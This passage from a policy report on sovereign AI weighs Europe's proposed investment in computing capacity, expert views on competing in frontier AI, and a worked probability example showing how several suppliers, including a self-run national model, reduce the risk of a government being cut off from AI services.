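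Money is the other obstacle. Nolan cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package that aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its two main laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. About 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who heads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

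More computing capacity would make three of the four options possible on a larger scale, but it would not determine which models run on it. If Europe tripled its capacity and used it all to run Claude and ChatGPT, it would have some protection against being cut off but almost none against a slant in the models' weights.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that Europe should compete in the AI race at all. She told Nolan that if the gap in ability is only a few percentage points, closing it may not justify the cost, and that smaller models that use less electricity would serve Europe better. She is probably right about drafting and summarising, but her argument is weaker for finding security flaws or planning a military operation, where an opponent may have the better model.

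In a white paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski conclude that Britain can't match American and Chinese developers, and recommend running frontier models locally instead. They also want access guarantees between governments, arguing that a commercial contract can't bind a government that issues an export order. A treaty would be better than a memorandum, though Washington could probably still invoke national security to get out of a treaty.

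They compare sovereign AI to satellite navigation. The mere possibility of the United States denying other countries GPS led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. The comparison fits the risk of losing access better than the risk of developer influence. Users can check a Galileo position against GPS and a surveyed point on the ground, but they have no comparable reference for checking a model's advice on whether to send troops.

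### Using several suppliers

A cheaper protection is to buy from more than one developer and keep each ready to take over. After the June order, companies rushed to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States, according to Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. How much a second supplier helps depends on whether the same event could cut off both.

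Take an invented case. Suppose each company has a 5% chance in any year of failing its customer for reasons of its own, such as bankruptcy or a contract dispute, and there is a 3% chance that Washington restricts all American models at once. A ministry with one American supplier faces this chance of losing its service:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0785, or about 8%

With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is:

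0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05² = 0.0324, or about 3%

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the US government, so a third or fourth American supplier would hardly reduce it. If the ministry instead runs the second model itself, with an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of losing both is 0.0785 × 0.05, or about 0.4%. The June order named only Anthropic, so a ministry with a ChatGPT contract could have kept using it. The September request also covered OpenAI, and the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to SC Media UK.

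An open-weight fallback may be less independent than it looks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington might ask its allies to join a ban on them. A country that agreed would then depend on American permission for both its main supplier and its fallback. The House committees' recommendations make this more likely, since one of their five sets of proposals is about durable rules and work with allies.

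Using several suppliers also helps with slant, but only if someone compares their models' answers. A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's advice, so a ministry would have to test models to choose its second one. Each additional system also raises costs, because staff have to secure, test and update it. A small country may not have enough experts to do this properly for even one system.

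A modest national model could be useful here even if no minister ever relied on it for advice. A ministry could put the same question to Apertus and ChatGPT and check which options only one of them mentions. A weaker model will often miss things because it is weaker, so a difference is only a reason for a person to look again. But if the national model's training data is public, an investigator can trace at least that model's answer to its origin. Training such a model also produces engineers who know how developers shape a model's answers, and a government needs them to audit the foreign models it will keep buying.
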